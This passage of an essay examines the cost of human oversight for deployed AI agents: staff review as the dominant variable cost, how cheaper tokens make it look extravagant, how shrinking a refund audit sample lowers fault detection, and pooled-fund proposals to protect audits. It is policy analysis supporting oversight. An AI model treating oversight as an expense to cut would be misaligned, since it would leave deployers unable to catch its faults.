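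### The cost of human attention

Even oversight that works is under pressure if it is the largest cost. In the McKinsey finding that Pan cites, human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of the bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the tokens the model used. Pan does not explain whether the oversight figure covers approvals, later checks or both. The figures mainly show that a manager who wants to save money will look at oversight first.

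Cheaper models would make the imbalance worse. Suppose each customer request costs $1, of which 72 cents pays for people, 23 cents for tokens and 5 cents for everything else. If token prices fell by 90%, the request would cost about 79 cents, and people would account for 91% of it. Oversight would look much more extravagant even though its cost had not changed.

The saving from weaker oversight is also certain and immediate, while the loss may never show. The shop's weekly audit of 652 refunds, with a catch rate of 90%, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of 70 faults. Halving the sample saves about $800 a week in staff time and lowers that chance to 77%. Halving it again lowers the chance to 52%. In most weeks the accounts would look better after each cut, because they would omit the faults the manager no longer finds.

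This process had already run its course in Gujarat's old audit market. Plants needed a report but did not need it to be accurate, so they bought cheap ones, and auditors who measured properly could not compete. The trial paid nearly twice the usual price, and the repeat measurements cost extra.

A deployer that knows which of its controls work can spend less without weakening them. Pan suggests that banks collect evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. The shop could stop asking staff to approve a type of refund if planted cases showed that staff caught almost nothing, and spend part of the saving on its audit. Its gateway can also protect the audit from cuts by renewing the agent's budget only if the manager has checked the full sample.

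That rule does not help if the shop's owner decides to change it. A regulator, insurer or trade association could remove that choice by charging every company that runs agents the same fee and using the money to assign auditors. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their central fund themselves, so the trial does not show whether factories, or companies that run agents, would be willing to pay for one.
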